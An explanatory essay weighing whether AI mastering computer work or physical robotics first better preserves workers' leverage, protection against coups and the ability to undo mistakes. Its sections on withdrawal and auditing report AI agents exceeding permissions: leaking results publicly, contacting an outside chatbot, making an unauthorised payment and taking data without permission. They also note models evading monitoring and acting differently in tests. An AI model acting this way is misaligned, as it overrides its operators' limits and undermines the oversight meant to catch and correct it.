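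Public and charitable money is small by comparison. CT Mirror's *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs amid AI boom* (2026) reports that RAISE US is starting with more than $500 million for education and training. Spread over 11 million people, that would be about $45 each.

### Would a robot boom create jobs first?

Binder thinks capable robots could at first set off an investment boom that increases the number of factory jobs while it lasts. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and underused factories would become profitable again. Since there would be few robots at the start, people would have to build the first large batches.

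Robot factories alone would not replace the lost office jobs. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would employ at most 160,000 construction and factory workers, about a tenth of the white-collar jobs that the United States is already missing. Most of the new jobs would have to be in mines, power stations, chip plants and the factories that supply them. The boom would also depend on investors believing that robots would soon be useful almost everywhere.

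The jobs might not be good ones. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for physical AI safety, describe a future in which a few companies own most robots while people do the physical work that machines cannot yet do. People in these jobs would follow a machine's instructions all day, as many warehouse workers already do, and recordings of their work could help train their replacements.

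Plentiful robots would put downward pressure on pay. A $30,000 robot that worked 8,000 hours a year for three years would cost $1.25 an hour. Even if repairs and electricity quadrupled that cost to $5, it would be less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A shortage of robots could keep wages high for a while, but anyone doing the same work as a robot would eventually have to compete with that price. People in jobs where customers want a human, such as childcare, would be better protected.

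### Why would governments still need their citizens?

People who lose their wages also lose bargaining power. Employers listen to workers who can strike, governments listen to people whose taxes they depend on, and rulers who rely on an army have to keep its soldiers loyal. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence on people does more to keep societies friendly to them than most of us realise.

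Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence an economy or a state. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without trying, because the system can't work without them. For example, a café sells coffee because people want it and have wages to pay for it. Workers have received about 60% of US output for more than a century, and that money has steered production towards what they want to buy.

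If AI did most of the work, workers would receive a much smaller share of income. Companies that insisted on human staff and human decisions would lose business to those that didn't. The companies that gained could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change. None of this requires an AI to lie or plan a takeover. People might remain comfortable while their influence dwindled, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

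Most pensioners can neither strike nor fight, but politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote. People without jobs could also vote to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. But a vote has force only if officials, judges and soldiers refuse to serve a government that ignores an election. If machines did those jobs too, voting rights would depend much more on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

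Binder compares governments in this future to those that depend on oil revenue. A ruler with oil income doesn't need to collect much tax, and so has less reason to give people a say. Binder thinks full automation could put every government in that position. The comparison fits the Gulf monarchies fairly well, since they give their citizens generous benefits but little political power.

Oil does not make this outcome inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tracked countries over many decades and found little sign that growing resource income had made them less democratic. This suggests that countries with strong institutions before automation have a better chance of keeping them. But even the richest oil state still needs people to police its streets and repair its pipelines, so none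 of these countries has experienced anything like full automation.

In the Gulf states, too, people can do essential work without gaining much power from it. Foreigners make up the great majority of Qatar's workforce, but they cannot vote in its elections, and an employer who loses one worker can usually recruit another from abroad. Workers have leverage only if they are hard to replace and able to act together.

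### Could robots replace soldiers?

In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because soldiers, including members of an elite unit, refused to storm the parliament building. Alt and colleagues argue that robots could remove this obstacle. A coup has always needed thousands of people to follow orders, but with an automated army it might need only a few people at the top. Robots would also make mass surveillance easier.

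This could happen before robots can do most physical work. A drone doesn't need hands to fire on a crowd, and flying is much easier for a machine than plumbing. But holding a country also involves searching buildings, guarding prisoners and keeping the drones working, and many of those jobs do require hands. People could therefore lose part of their protection against a coup early in either order, but they would lose it sooner and more completely if robotics came first.

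In a robotics-first world, programmers would gain some of the leverage that soldiers lost. Human engineers would still write the robots' software, and they could refuse to build an army that obeyed one person. They could also add checks, such as requiring several officials to approve an attack. But there would be far fewer engineers than there are soldiers now, and a ruler could pay or threaten a few hundred engineers more easily than a whole army. Once the software was finished, the ruler would need them only for updates and repairs.

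If AI mastered software first, armies would still use soldiers, but AI could make it harder for them to disobey. A soldier who doesn't want to hurt protesters can arrive late or aim too high. If every helmet had a camera and an AI watched the footage, officers would notice soldiers doing this. AI could also read soldiers' messages and identify those likely to refuse before anyone gave the order. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people, and AI could do much of that work without staff or informers.

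### Which forms of leverage would disappear first?

| Source of leverage | If software comes first | If robotics comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes by office workers | Weaken first | Last until AI masters computer work |
| Strikes by physical workers | May become more effective for a time | Weaken first |
| Taxes on wages | A few high earners lose their pay first | Many lower earners lose their pay first |
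| Soldiers' refusal to obey | Lasts longer, under closer supervision | Weakens first, though programmers can refuse |

Two recent strikes illustrate the first two rows. CFG notes that TikTok's content moderators in Germany went on strike in July 2025 because they feared AI was taking their jobs. Their employer could hope to use that AI instead of meeting their demands. In October 2024, about 45,000 US dockworkers stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Nobody could replace them at short notice, and within three days they had an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years. They later won a contract that limits automation.

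Governments would lose tax revenue sooner in a software-first world. Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Axios reports that the main white-collar industries employ about 20% of US workers but produce more than 40% of the country's output. If those workers lost their pay, the government would have to replace the lost revenue by taxing AI companies. It would then depend on a few companies instead of millions of employees, and those companies could threaten to move or stop investing.

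On balance, software-first seems better for ordinary people's bargaining power. It takes leverage from office workers first, but it leaves people in the armed forces and in the jobs society can't go a week without. Robotics-first takes away the most widely held kind of leverage and makes it easier for a small group to rule by force.

### Would physical workers keep their leverage once AI supervises them?

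This advantage depends on physical workers remaining hard to replace. An employer facing a strike could hire beginners and have an AI talk them through the job. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI help made little difference to novices, so this probably wouldn't work well yet for skilled trades. It would work sooner for jobs such as packing boxes, where a new worker already needs only a few hours of training. Employers could also use AI to redirect deliveries around a closed port or identify strike organisers.

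Former office workers could also weaken physical workers' bargaining power by competing with them for jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, argues in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown that workers can demand better wages when employers have to compete for them. He wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments. Cash payments might replace lost wages, but they wouldn't give recipients the bargaining power that workers have when they can strike.

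The credentials that keep office workers out of many growing jobs also protect the people who already have those jobs. If any former office worker could legally wire a house with an AI's help, more people would find work, but licensed electricians would have much less power to refuse work. A government that relaxed licensing rules to reduce unemployment would therefore also reduce the leverage physical workers had left.

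Workers could use their leverage while it lasts to win something more lasting, as the dockworkers did with their contract. They might demand shares in the companies that automate their jobs, or laws that require human soldiers and police to approve the use of force. But they might not do so in time if the transition follows Leicht's two phases. In the first, employment would be stable and new kinds of jobs would appear, so people who warned of the second would seem wrong just as their proposals became most necessary.

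## Which mistakes are easier to notice and undo?

People will make mistakes whichever skill AI masters first, so a lot depends on how soon they notice them and how much they can still undo. They might need to reverse a single act, such as a payment or a surgical cut, or withdraw a whole system, such as a model with a million users or a fleet of robots. They might also want to return to older ways of working after a society has rebuilt its offices, factories and homes around AI. People may be able to do some of these things but not others.

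### Can people undo a single act?

Most software mistakes are easier to undo than physical ones. A bank can refund a wrong payment, for example. Perlo and colleagues imagine a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The patient could hope only for compensation or a transplant, and it might not be clear who should pay.

The main exception is information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found a better way to train a small language model on a public benchmark, where people compete to finish training in the fewest steps. The model was supposed to post its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it also put them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other competitors had already seen it. Competitors then cited the method in six successive world records,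 which reduced the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of the six was set by a model that had read the posting, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Nobody was hurt, but a method for making a virus more infectious could spread in the same way. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are just as hard to take back once leaked, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help. Unlike a robot's mistake, which usually harms people nearby, a leak can endanger people anywhere.

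Robots are also harder to interrupt safely. A chatbot can stop in the middle of a sentence, but a robot carrying a patient has to put the patient down first. On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped. Because its software had misjudged the collision, it then tried to pull over, which is normally safe. In doing so, it dragged her about six metres.

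### How quickly can people withdraw a whole system?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it almost at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if that system fails.

Deciding to stop an AI can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in its network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The job stopped two and a half hours after the investigation began. A 35-second switch would account for less than half a per cent of such a delay, so a faster switch would help very little.

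OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as it reports in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It used the time to investigate and to add two independent barriers to internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the company's first over safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI added that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. These pauses show that a company can stop and restart training without losing much except time, but they are weaker evidence about stopping a model that hospitals and banks use every day.

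A model that is running somewhere else is also harder to stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people first have to find out where the AI is running, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that switch. A company can block one customer who misuses a model, but stopping an agent that has escaped onto other people's computers might require several organisations to disconnect networks or whole data centres, along with everything else that runs on them. If someone has copied the weights, there may be no single switch.

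Undoing a software mistake can require site visits. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Getting nearly all of them working again took more than a week.

Alt and colleagues argue that physical AI makes it harder to return to an earlier version, test a system in isolation or shut it down. Engineers might routinely have to visit warehouses, hospitals and private homes to do this work. A permanent network connection would let them stop robots remotely, but it would also give hackers a way in and could expose what the robots see in people's homes. A robot with access to its own hardware might also remove a safety device.

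The time it takes to undo a mistake depends heavily on how many robots need a visit from a technician. If each technician can visit ten robots a day, a thousand technicians could reach 100,000 robots in ten days, but would need almost three years to reach 10 million.

One big advantage of robots is that people can count and locate them. When Waymo recalled its driverless taxis in November 2026, the recall covered all 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody could be so sure of having found every copy of a leaked model. Robots also spread more slowly than software. If their number doubled every year, a fault that went unnoticed for two months would be in about 12% more robots when someone found it.

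### Does a recall fix the problem?

A company can often carry out a driverless-car recall by sending new software to every car, without bringing them to a garage. But correcting the mistake is much harder than sending the update.

In April and May 2026, several Waymo taxis in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past closure signs and into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive and in June recalled nearly 3,900 of them. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) adds that every recalled car had the fault. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, a mistake in shared software affects every car in the fleet, even if it has appeared in only a few places.

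The June recall, Waymo's fourth in 28 months according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026), did not end the problem. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the first.

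An earlier correction may have failed too. Some Waymo taxis had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the correction had worked.

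Returning to an older version would not have helped if that version had the same fault. Keeping the cars off freeways was more reliable, and Waymo could do this because it operates the taxis itself. A manufacturer that had sold millions of household robots would find it harder to keep them all out of kitchens.

### Is software easier to audit?

Software work seems much easier to audit than physical work, because a computer can record every command an AI gives, while nobody has a complete record of what a plumber does in a day. People can use command logs to find mistakes long after they happen. OpenAI found several of its agents' unauthorised actions only by going back through such logs.

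But the records are useful only when someone examines them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by 16 October. Most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent made an unauthorised payment using a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

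| Mistake | Date | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent makes an unauthorised payment | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI discovered it in September |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | A person was investigating within about 18 minutes |
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | California suspended the company's permits after 22 days |
| Waymo taxis enter freeway construction zones | April and May 2026 | Waymo issued a recall in June |
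| Waymo taxis keep passing stopped school buses | After 17 November 2025 | NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026 |

OpenAI now monitors all of its training and evaluation, and the September case suggests that this can reduce the delay from months to minutes. But the 19 cases include only incidents that OpenAI eventually found. If it missed others, the true delays are longer than the list shows.

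People could not read all these records themselves. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* reports that one of OpenAI's models has reviewed tens of millions of agent interactions. If a person needed one minute for each, 30 million would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

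Even a good monitor can overwhelm the people who check its alerts. Suppose 300 of those 30 million interactions, or one in 100,000, are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of them finds 270. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless interactions, it produces about 30,000 false alarms, so people have to check around 110 alerts for each real problem they find.

A complete record may still not reveal why an AI did something. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, The Next Web reports. Before the unauthorised payment, the model wrote that the money in the wallet was "effectively abandoned", but that may not have been its real reason. Models have also sometimes tried to evade monitoring, so a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

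Physical acts are easier for outsiders to notice. Passengers, road workers and police can all see a driverless taxi in a closed lane. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and to report serious ones within days. By contrast, the analyst Lian Jye Su describes OpenAI's system for disclosing incidents as "internal and voluntary" in Chan (2026), *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI wrote to it.

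Outsiders may still need the company's records to find out what happened. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Other physical mistakes have no witnesses. If a robot wires a house badly and another robot plasters over the wall, the first sign of trouble may be a fire ten years later.

A robot's behaviour is also harder to check in advance. A language model produces text, which a person or another model can read before anyone acts on it. Many models that drive robots produce movements instead, and a list of joint angles means little without knowledge of the scene. The same motion could hand a toddler a cup or a knife. Alt and colleagues point out that nobody can list every safe and unsafe situation in a kitchen with a child in it. A program that checked the robot's movements would need cameras and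 another AI to interpret the scene, and that AI could also be wrong. The check would also have to be very fast, since a robot may correct its movements many times a second.

Testing does not fully solve this. Engineers cannot ethically put a real child in front of a robot to see whether the robot acts dangerously, and Alt and colleagues expect advanced models to recognise simulations and perhaps behave differently in them.

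If AI masters software first, robots could be somewhat easier to audit, provided that general models control them by writing programs, which people can read and test. If AI masters physical manipulation first, robots would more likely run on specialised models that output only movement. The advantage of software coming first would shrink if AI wrote far more code than people could check.

### What happens after society has adapted?

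A society can become so dependent on machines that it can't realistically switch them off. Alt and colleagues explain that people redesign spaces around what machines do well, as has already happened in some warehouses and ports. They compare this to cities planned around cars. One law could ban cars from such a city, but people would still live miles from the nearest shop.

A warehouse designed for robots might have no lighting, heating or aisles wide enough for people. Its owner could turn off the robots immediately, but might need a year of building work before people could replace them. Offices are easier to convert back. If a company stopped using AI for its accounts, it would still have desks and computers, though it might need to hire accountants.

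People can lose skills whichever AI masters first. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation", because people who only supervise a machine lose practice but have to take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. Alt and colleagues apply this to robots, but software has the same effect. After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during bowel examinations, the doctors found growths in about 22% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28% before. Other things may have changed too, but the drop came within months.

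A profession takes longer to disappear than one person's skill takes to fade. If careers last 40 years and nobody new enters a trade, a quarter of its workers will have retired after ten years and half after twenty. The remaining workers could still train others. People could therefore return to the trade fairly easily if the gap between the two kinds of AI skill is short, but it would be much harder after several decades.

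Manual skills, like those used to restore Ukraine's electricity, would also decline if AI mastered physical manipulation first, whereas programming skills would decline if it mastered software first. Programming is probably easier to relearn, since it needs only a computer and much of the knowledge is written down, but people would also need it to check the AI that had replaced them.

At this level, robotics-first looks harder to reverse. People would take longer to become dependent on robots, which would give them time to object, but that dependence would be built into physical infrastructure as well as habits.

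### Do visible accidents lead to earlier regulation?

People who would prefer AI to master physical manipulation first can reply that robots' mistakes would at least be obvious. A warehouse injury has a date, a place and a victim, so journalists can report it and politicians can respond before the same machine is widely used. Perlo and colleagues also think alarming incidents could quickly make robots a political priority.

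Driverless cars offer some support for this. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the accident, and General Motors gave up its robotaxi business the following year. California also barred Waymo from freeways, even though Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

Visible harm does not always lead to quick action. Alt and colleagues note that large numbers of workers in 1830s Britain lost hands or fingers to factory machines. Parliament did not require factories to fence off dangerous machinery until 1844. The victims were poor, and the factory owners had money and influence. Harm from driverless taxis may get a faster response because the taxis share the road with voters and journalists.

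Software failures can also prompt governments to act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, injuring nobody. About eleven weeks later, California's governor issued an order to advance work on an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues note that members of Congress have also proposed kill-switch laws. The break-in may have attracted so much attention because it was dramatic and OpenAI disclosed it, so quieter failures might have much less effect.

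Accidents also tend to produce rules against the same kind of accident. According to Alt and colleagues, current robot safety standards mostly concern injuries from impact, and driverless-car safety is mainly about avoiding contact. But a household robot has to touch things and people to be useful. Perlo and colleagues write that existing tests suit machines that stay the same after they go on sale, while AI-controlled robots may keep learning. Finger injuries might lead to better guards on robot arms without leading anyone to examine who controls ten million robots or how fast factories are building more.

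Rules for software are at an even earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that companies should have to document their safety measures before they continue training their most advanced models. It wants this documentation to become as rigorous as the safety arguments in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. In the meantime, governments could require AI companies to report serious incidents within days, as they already do for driverless-car crashes. That would offset some of the advantage robots have because their mistakes are easier to see, although companies can report only the incidents they notice.

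## Could anyone change the order, and would it help?

Governments usually regulate a technology after people have started using it. They could also try to influence which technology arrives first by speeding one up or slowing another down, an approach called differential technological development. For example, a government could fund vaccine research and restrict work on more infectious viruses, so that doctors have a vaccine before anyone needs it.

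The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could affect how fast it arrived and perhaps the order in which technologies arrived. For example, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people build defences against dangerous nanomachines, while nanomachines would do little to make superintelligence safer.

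Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Nielsen also finds that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield can help defend a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Robots are just as ambiguous, since a machine that could restore electricity after a cyberattack might also replace soldiers who would refuse to join a coup.

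Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they suggest delaying some risky technologies while advancing defences, safety measures and less dangerous substitutes. They conclude that people can sometimes make useful predictions about a technology's effects and change its timing, and they cite the progress of low-emission technologies as a success. But solar power took decades to become cheap, whereas AI may master computer work within a few years.

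### What could usefully come before an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order of AI's effects "might be pretty malleable". The most worrying scenario, it argues, is a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has little effect on the world until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Governments would then face the hardest problem with roughly the institutions they have today.

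Forethought compares this with two gentler paths. In the first, a turbocharged economy, AI agents spread through many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage them before AI research takes off. This could leave society richer and more experienced, or in turmoil over unemployment. In the second, AI starts by improving how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements. Forethought would like to speed up changes that do little to bring superintelligence closer, such as tools that help rivals coordinate.

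Such tools may not need many users. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a version of the same article with fuller notes, gives the example of automated forecasting. Journalists could use it in their articles, much as satellite data already improves the weather forecasts that everyone sees.

Forethought argues against preparing only for superintelligence, which some people favour because it matters most. Technology rarely advances in one large jump, it says, so weaker systems should change the world first. It adds that only people alive before those early changes can shape them, whereas many more people and a great deal of AI labour will be available to work on later problems. The effects on hiring and cyberattacks in 2026 support the claim that weaker systems will change the world first. But Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests there may be little time for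 other changes to help.

Forethought includes advanced robotics among the changes that might come early, but it most wants to speed up certain kinds of computer work. The most useful reordering may therefore be within software, with forecasting, negotiation and safety research coming before automated AI research. Training models in that order would be hard, because they learn many skills together from the same broad training. A company has more control over how it uses a model, and could give more of its chips to safety research and fewer to building a successor.

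### What would speeding or slowing each technology do?

Nobody is likely to reverse the order of software and robotics now, because AI is already so far ahead on computer work, but people could still lengthen or shorten the gap between them.

In the earlier example, AI mastered computer work in 2030 and physical work in 2034. Suppose someone delays software by x years. Robots also depend on software, so some fraction c of that delay carries over to them, and the gap in years becomes

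4 − (1 − c)x.

A two-year delay to software leaves the gap at four years if robots depend entirely on better general AI (c = 1), but halves it if they depend only on better motors and hands (c = 0). Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also run machines, which implies that c is near 1. Lee's doubts about robot bodies imply a lower c. The table shows the effect of moving each technology by two years, with x = −2 when software speeds up.

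| Move | AI masters computer work | AI masters physical work | Gap | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow software | 2032 | 2034 to 2036 | 2 to 4 years | Office workers, and rivals that don't slow down |
| Speed software | 2028 | 2032 to 2034 | 4 to 6 years | Leading AI companies and their customers |
| Slow robots | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years | Physical workers |
| Speed robots | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years | Robot makers, and people who need care |

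Slowing software is the only one of the four moves that gives people more time before strong AI arrives. But a limit might bind careful companies more than reckless ones, and if chips kept accumulating during the delay, progress could be faster once the limit ended.

Speeding up software can lengthen the gap, but only by making the danger arrive sooner. It might also slow an intelligence explosion, because AI would start automating research when the world had fewer chips. That benefit is small compared with losing two years of preparation.

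Slowing robotics looks better for people's leverage, since AI would depend longer on people for physical work and strong AI would arrive no sooner. But people would have to use that leverage. An AI that had already taken over through money, persuasion or hacking could order them to build the robots.

Speeding up robots does nothing by itself to delay software. It could do so if robotics took money and chips from other AI work, but the effect would probably be small. If the chips available for developing software double every year, losing 5% of them to robotics would set software back by

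log₂(1 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.07 years, or about 27 days.

Robots might later more than make up for this by building chip factories. Someone who speeds up robots to avoid a sudden intelligence explosion could therefore face one almost as soon as they would have anyway, and then lose the protection of AI's dependence on people two years sooner. People would gain some experience with capable machines, but probably much less than a two-year delay to software would give them.

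### Could governments slow down software?

Governments can already interfere with the release of AI models. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 days after Anthropic released it. Limiting how fast companies develop new models is harder, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

The draft SAFE AI Act would address this directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally. The rival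 MONITOR Act mainly requires approval before release.

A limit on capability growth needs an agreed measure of capability. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company could argue for years about whether it had broken the limit. Chips are easier to count, but better software gets more out of the same chips. A regulator would probably have to limit both and adjust the limits often.

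The draft may also be too slow. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If AI kept improving 1.9 times as fast as it did before late 2025, those 18 months would bring as much progress as almost three years at the earlier pace. Congress would have to pass the bill first, and only one Republican backs it so far.

Public opinion may help. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says that states could set stronger rules than the federal ones. But a US law could not slow a laboratory in China, and a limit on general models might also slow the robots they control, leaving the gap much the same.

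*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI by one more year might reduce the total risk to humanity, but that a delay of centuries probably would not. Safety research would bring smaller and smaller gains, while people might invent other dangerous technologies. Suppose the first extra year of research cuts the risk from AI by one percentage point, each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before, and every year of waiting adds 0.1 points of other risk. The fourth year would still be worthwhile, because it would cut AI risk by 0.125 points, but the fifth would cut it by only 0.0625.

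### Could governments slow down robots?

Most governments interested in robotics are trying to speed up its progress. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. In March 2025 China announced a state-backed fund that aims to attract around one trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for technologies including robotics and AI. But that November, China's economic planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots and that a bubble could form.

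American policy has focused more on AI software and chips. In September 2025 the US government opened an investigation that could lead to tariffs on imported robots. Tariffs would make robots more expensive for American factories at first, but might encourage companies to build more of them in the US.

Private investors also favour software. Figure, an American humanoid maker, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, a large sum for robotics. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investment that year, much of it on data centres. An extra $10 billion would therefore speed up robotics far more than software, so speeding up robotics to shorten the gap is also one of the easiest changes to pay for.

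Binder thinks a ban on robots would fail. If one US state banned them, companies would build in another. If the whole US gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots, and any country that broke the ban could become vastly richer within a few years. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times as much production, including of weapons.

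This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay. Binder accepts that regulation would slow robots down, but considers a few years unimportant compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. But a few years matter a great deal to the gap, since four more would double it in the example.

Nielsen argues that an imperfect ban is still worth having, like a front-door lock that a determined burglar could get past. Even without a ban, public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive. Restricting a key supplier can also slow a technology. The Dutch company ASML dominates the most advanced machines for printing chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a competitor might need more than a decade to catch up. Robotics has no equally obvious bottleneck. Precision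 gears are scarce, but more companies could learn to make them.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* objects to how quickly people dismiss the idea. It points out that some of them believe they might build a machine that remakes the world, yet consider it delusional to think many people could agree to wait. The point is fair, though it doesn't explain how two rival governments could trust each other. Robot factories might be a good place to start, since inspectors can find a factory much more easily than they can detect a new training method.

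Delay would also do harm. Binder estimates that full automation could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, according to the World Health Organization. If driverless vehicles could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. A government could reduce this harm by allowing driverless taxis and care robots while restricting factories that build more factories without people.

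Another option is to limit how fast the number of robots grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which slow growth lets people learn whether a technology is harmful, and suggests extending the model to include the time people need to fix the harm. It assumes that fixing a technology gets no easier, and may get harder, as more people use it. Suppose engineers have a 20% chance each year of fixing a dangerous flaw while there are 10,000 robots, but only a 5% chance once there are 10 million. Over three years, they would have a 49% chance of fixing it in the small fleet and a 14% chance in the large one. The limit could rise as evidence of safety accumulated, which would make it easier for companies to accept than a ban.

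### What would help in either order?

Some measurements, such as a count of the people AI still needs, would be useful even if nobody managed to change either date. That count came up in the debate between Cotra and Lee, and Cotra would like it to cover the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the power industry.

Counting employees could be misleading if companies automate most of each job and then expand, as Lee expects. If the chip industry automated 95% of its work and grew twentyfold, it would employ as many people as before, but each chip would need a twentieth as much human labour. The measure should therefore also include how much labour each chip or unit of electricity needs, how easily someone else could do the work, and how long production would continue if the workers left.

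Essential services could also keep manual controls and staff who practise using them. A water plant, for example, needs valves that a person can turn by hand whatever the computers do. Four days of drills a year would take less than 2% of an employee's working time. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them, partly because of worries about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. Relearning was easy because some people still knew how, but a power station that has run without staff for 30 years may have nobody left who can run it by hand.

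A stricter measure would limit full automation in the industries that matter most for control, such as chipmaking, electricity and weapons. AI can't expand without chips and electricity, and whoever makes weapons without human workers needs fewer people's consent to use force. Governments could reserve certain jobs in these industries for people, such as restarting a power station or approving a new production line. The jobs would have to require skill, because an AI could easily replace or bribe someone whose only task was to press a button.

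If Binder is right that production could grow twentyfold with people still doing one task in 20, production could double every year for more than four years before the rule slowed growth. Companies would then press governments to repeal it.

Limits on weapons production would be the hardest to agree on. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. So rivals can accept a narrow limit on automation, but this one didn't require either side to give up any weapons. A country that kept people in its drone factories could end up with far fewer drones than a rival that didn't, so it would probably want to inspect the rival's factories before agreeing to a limit.
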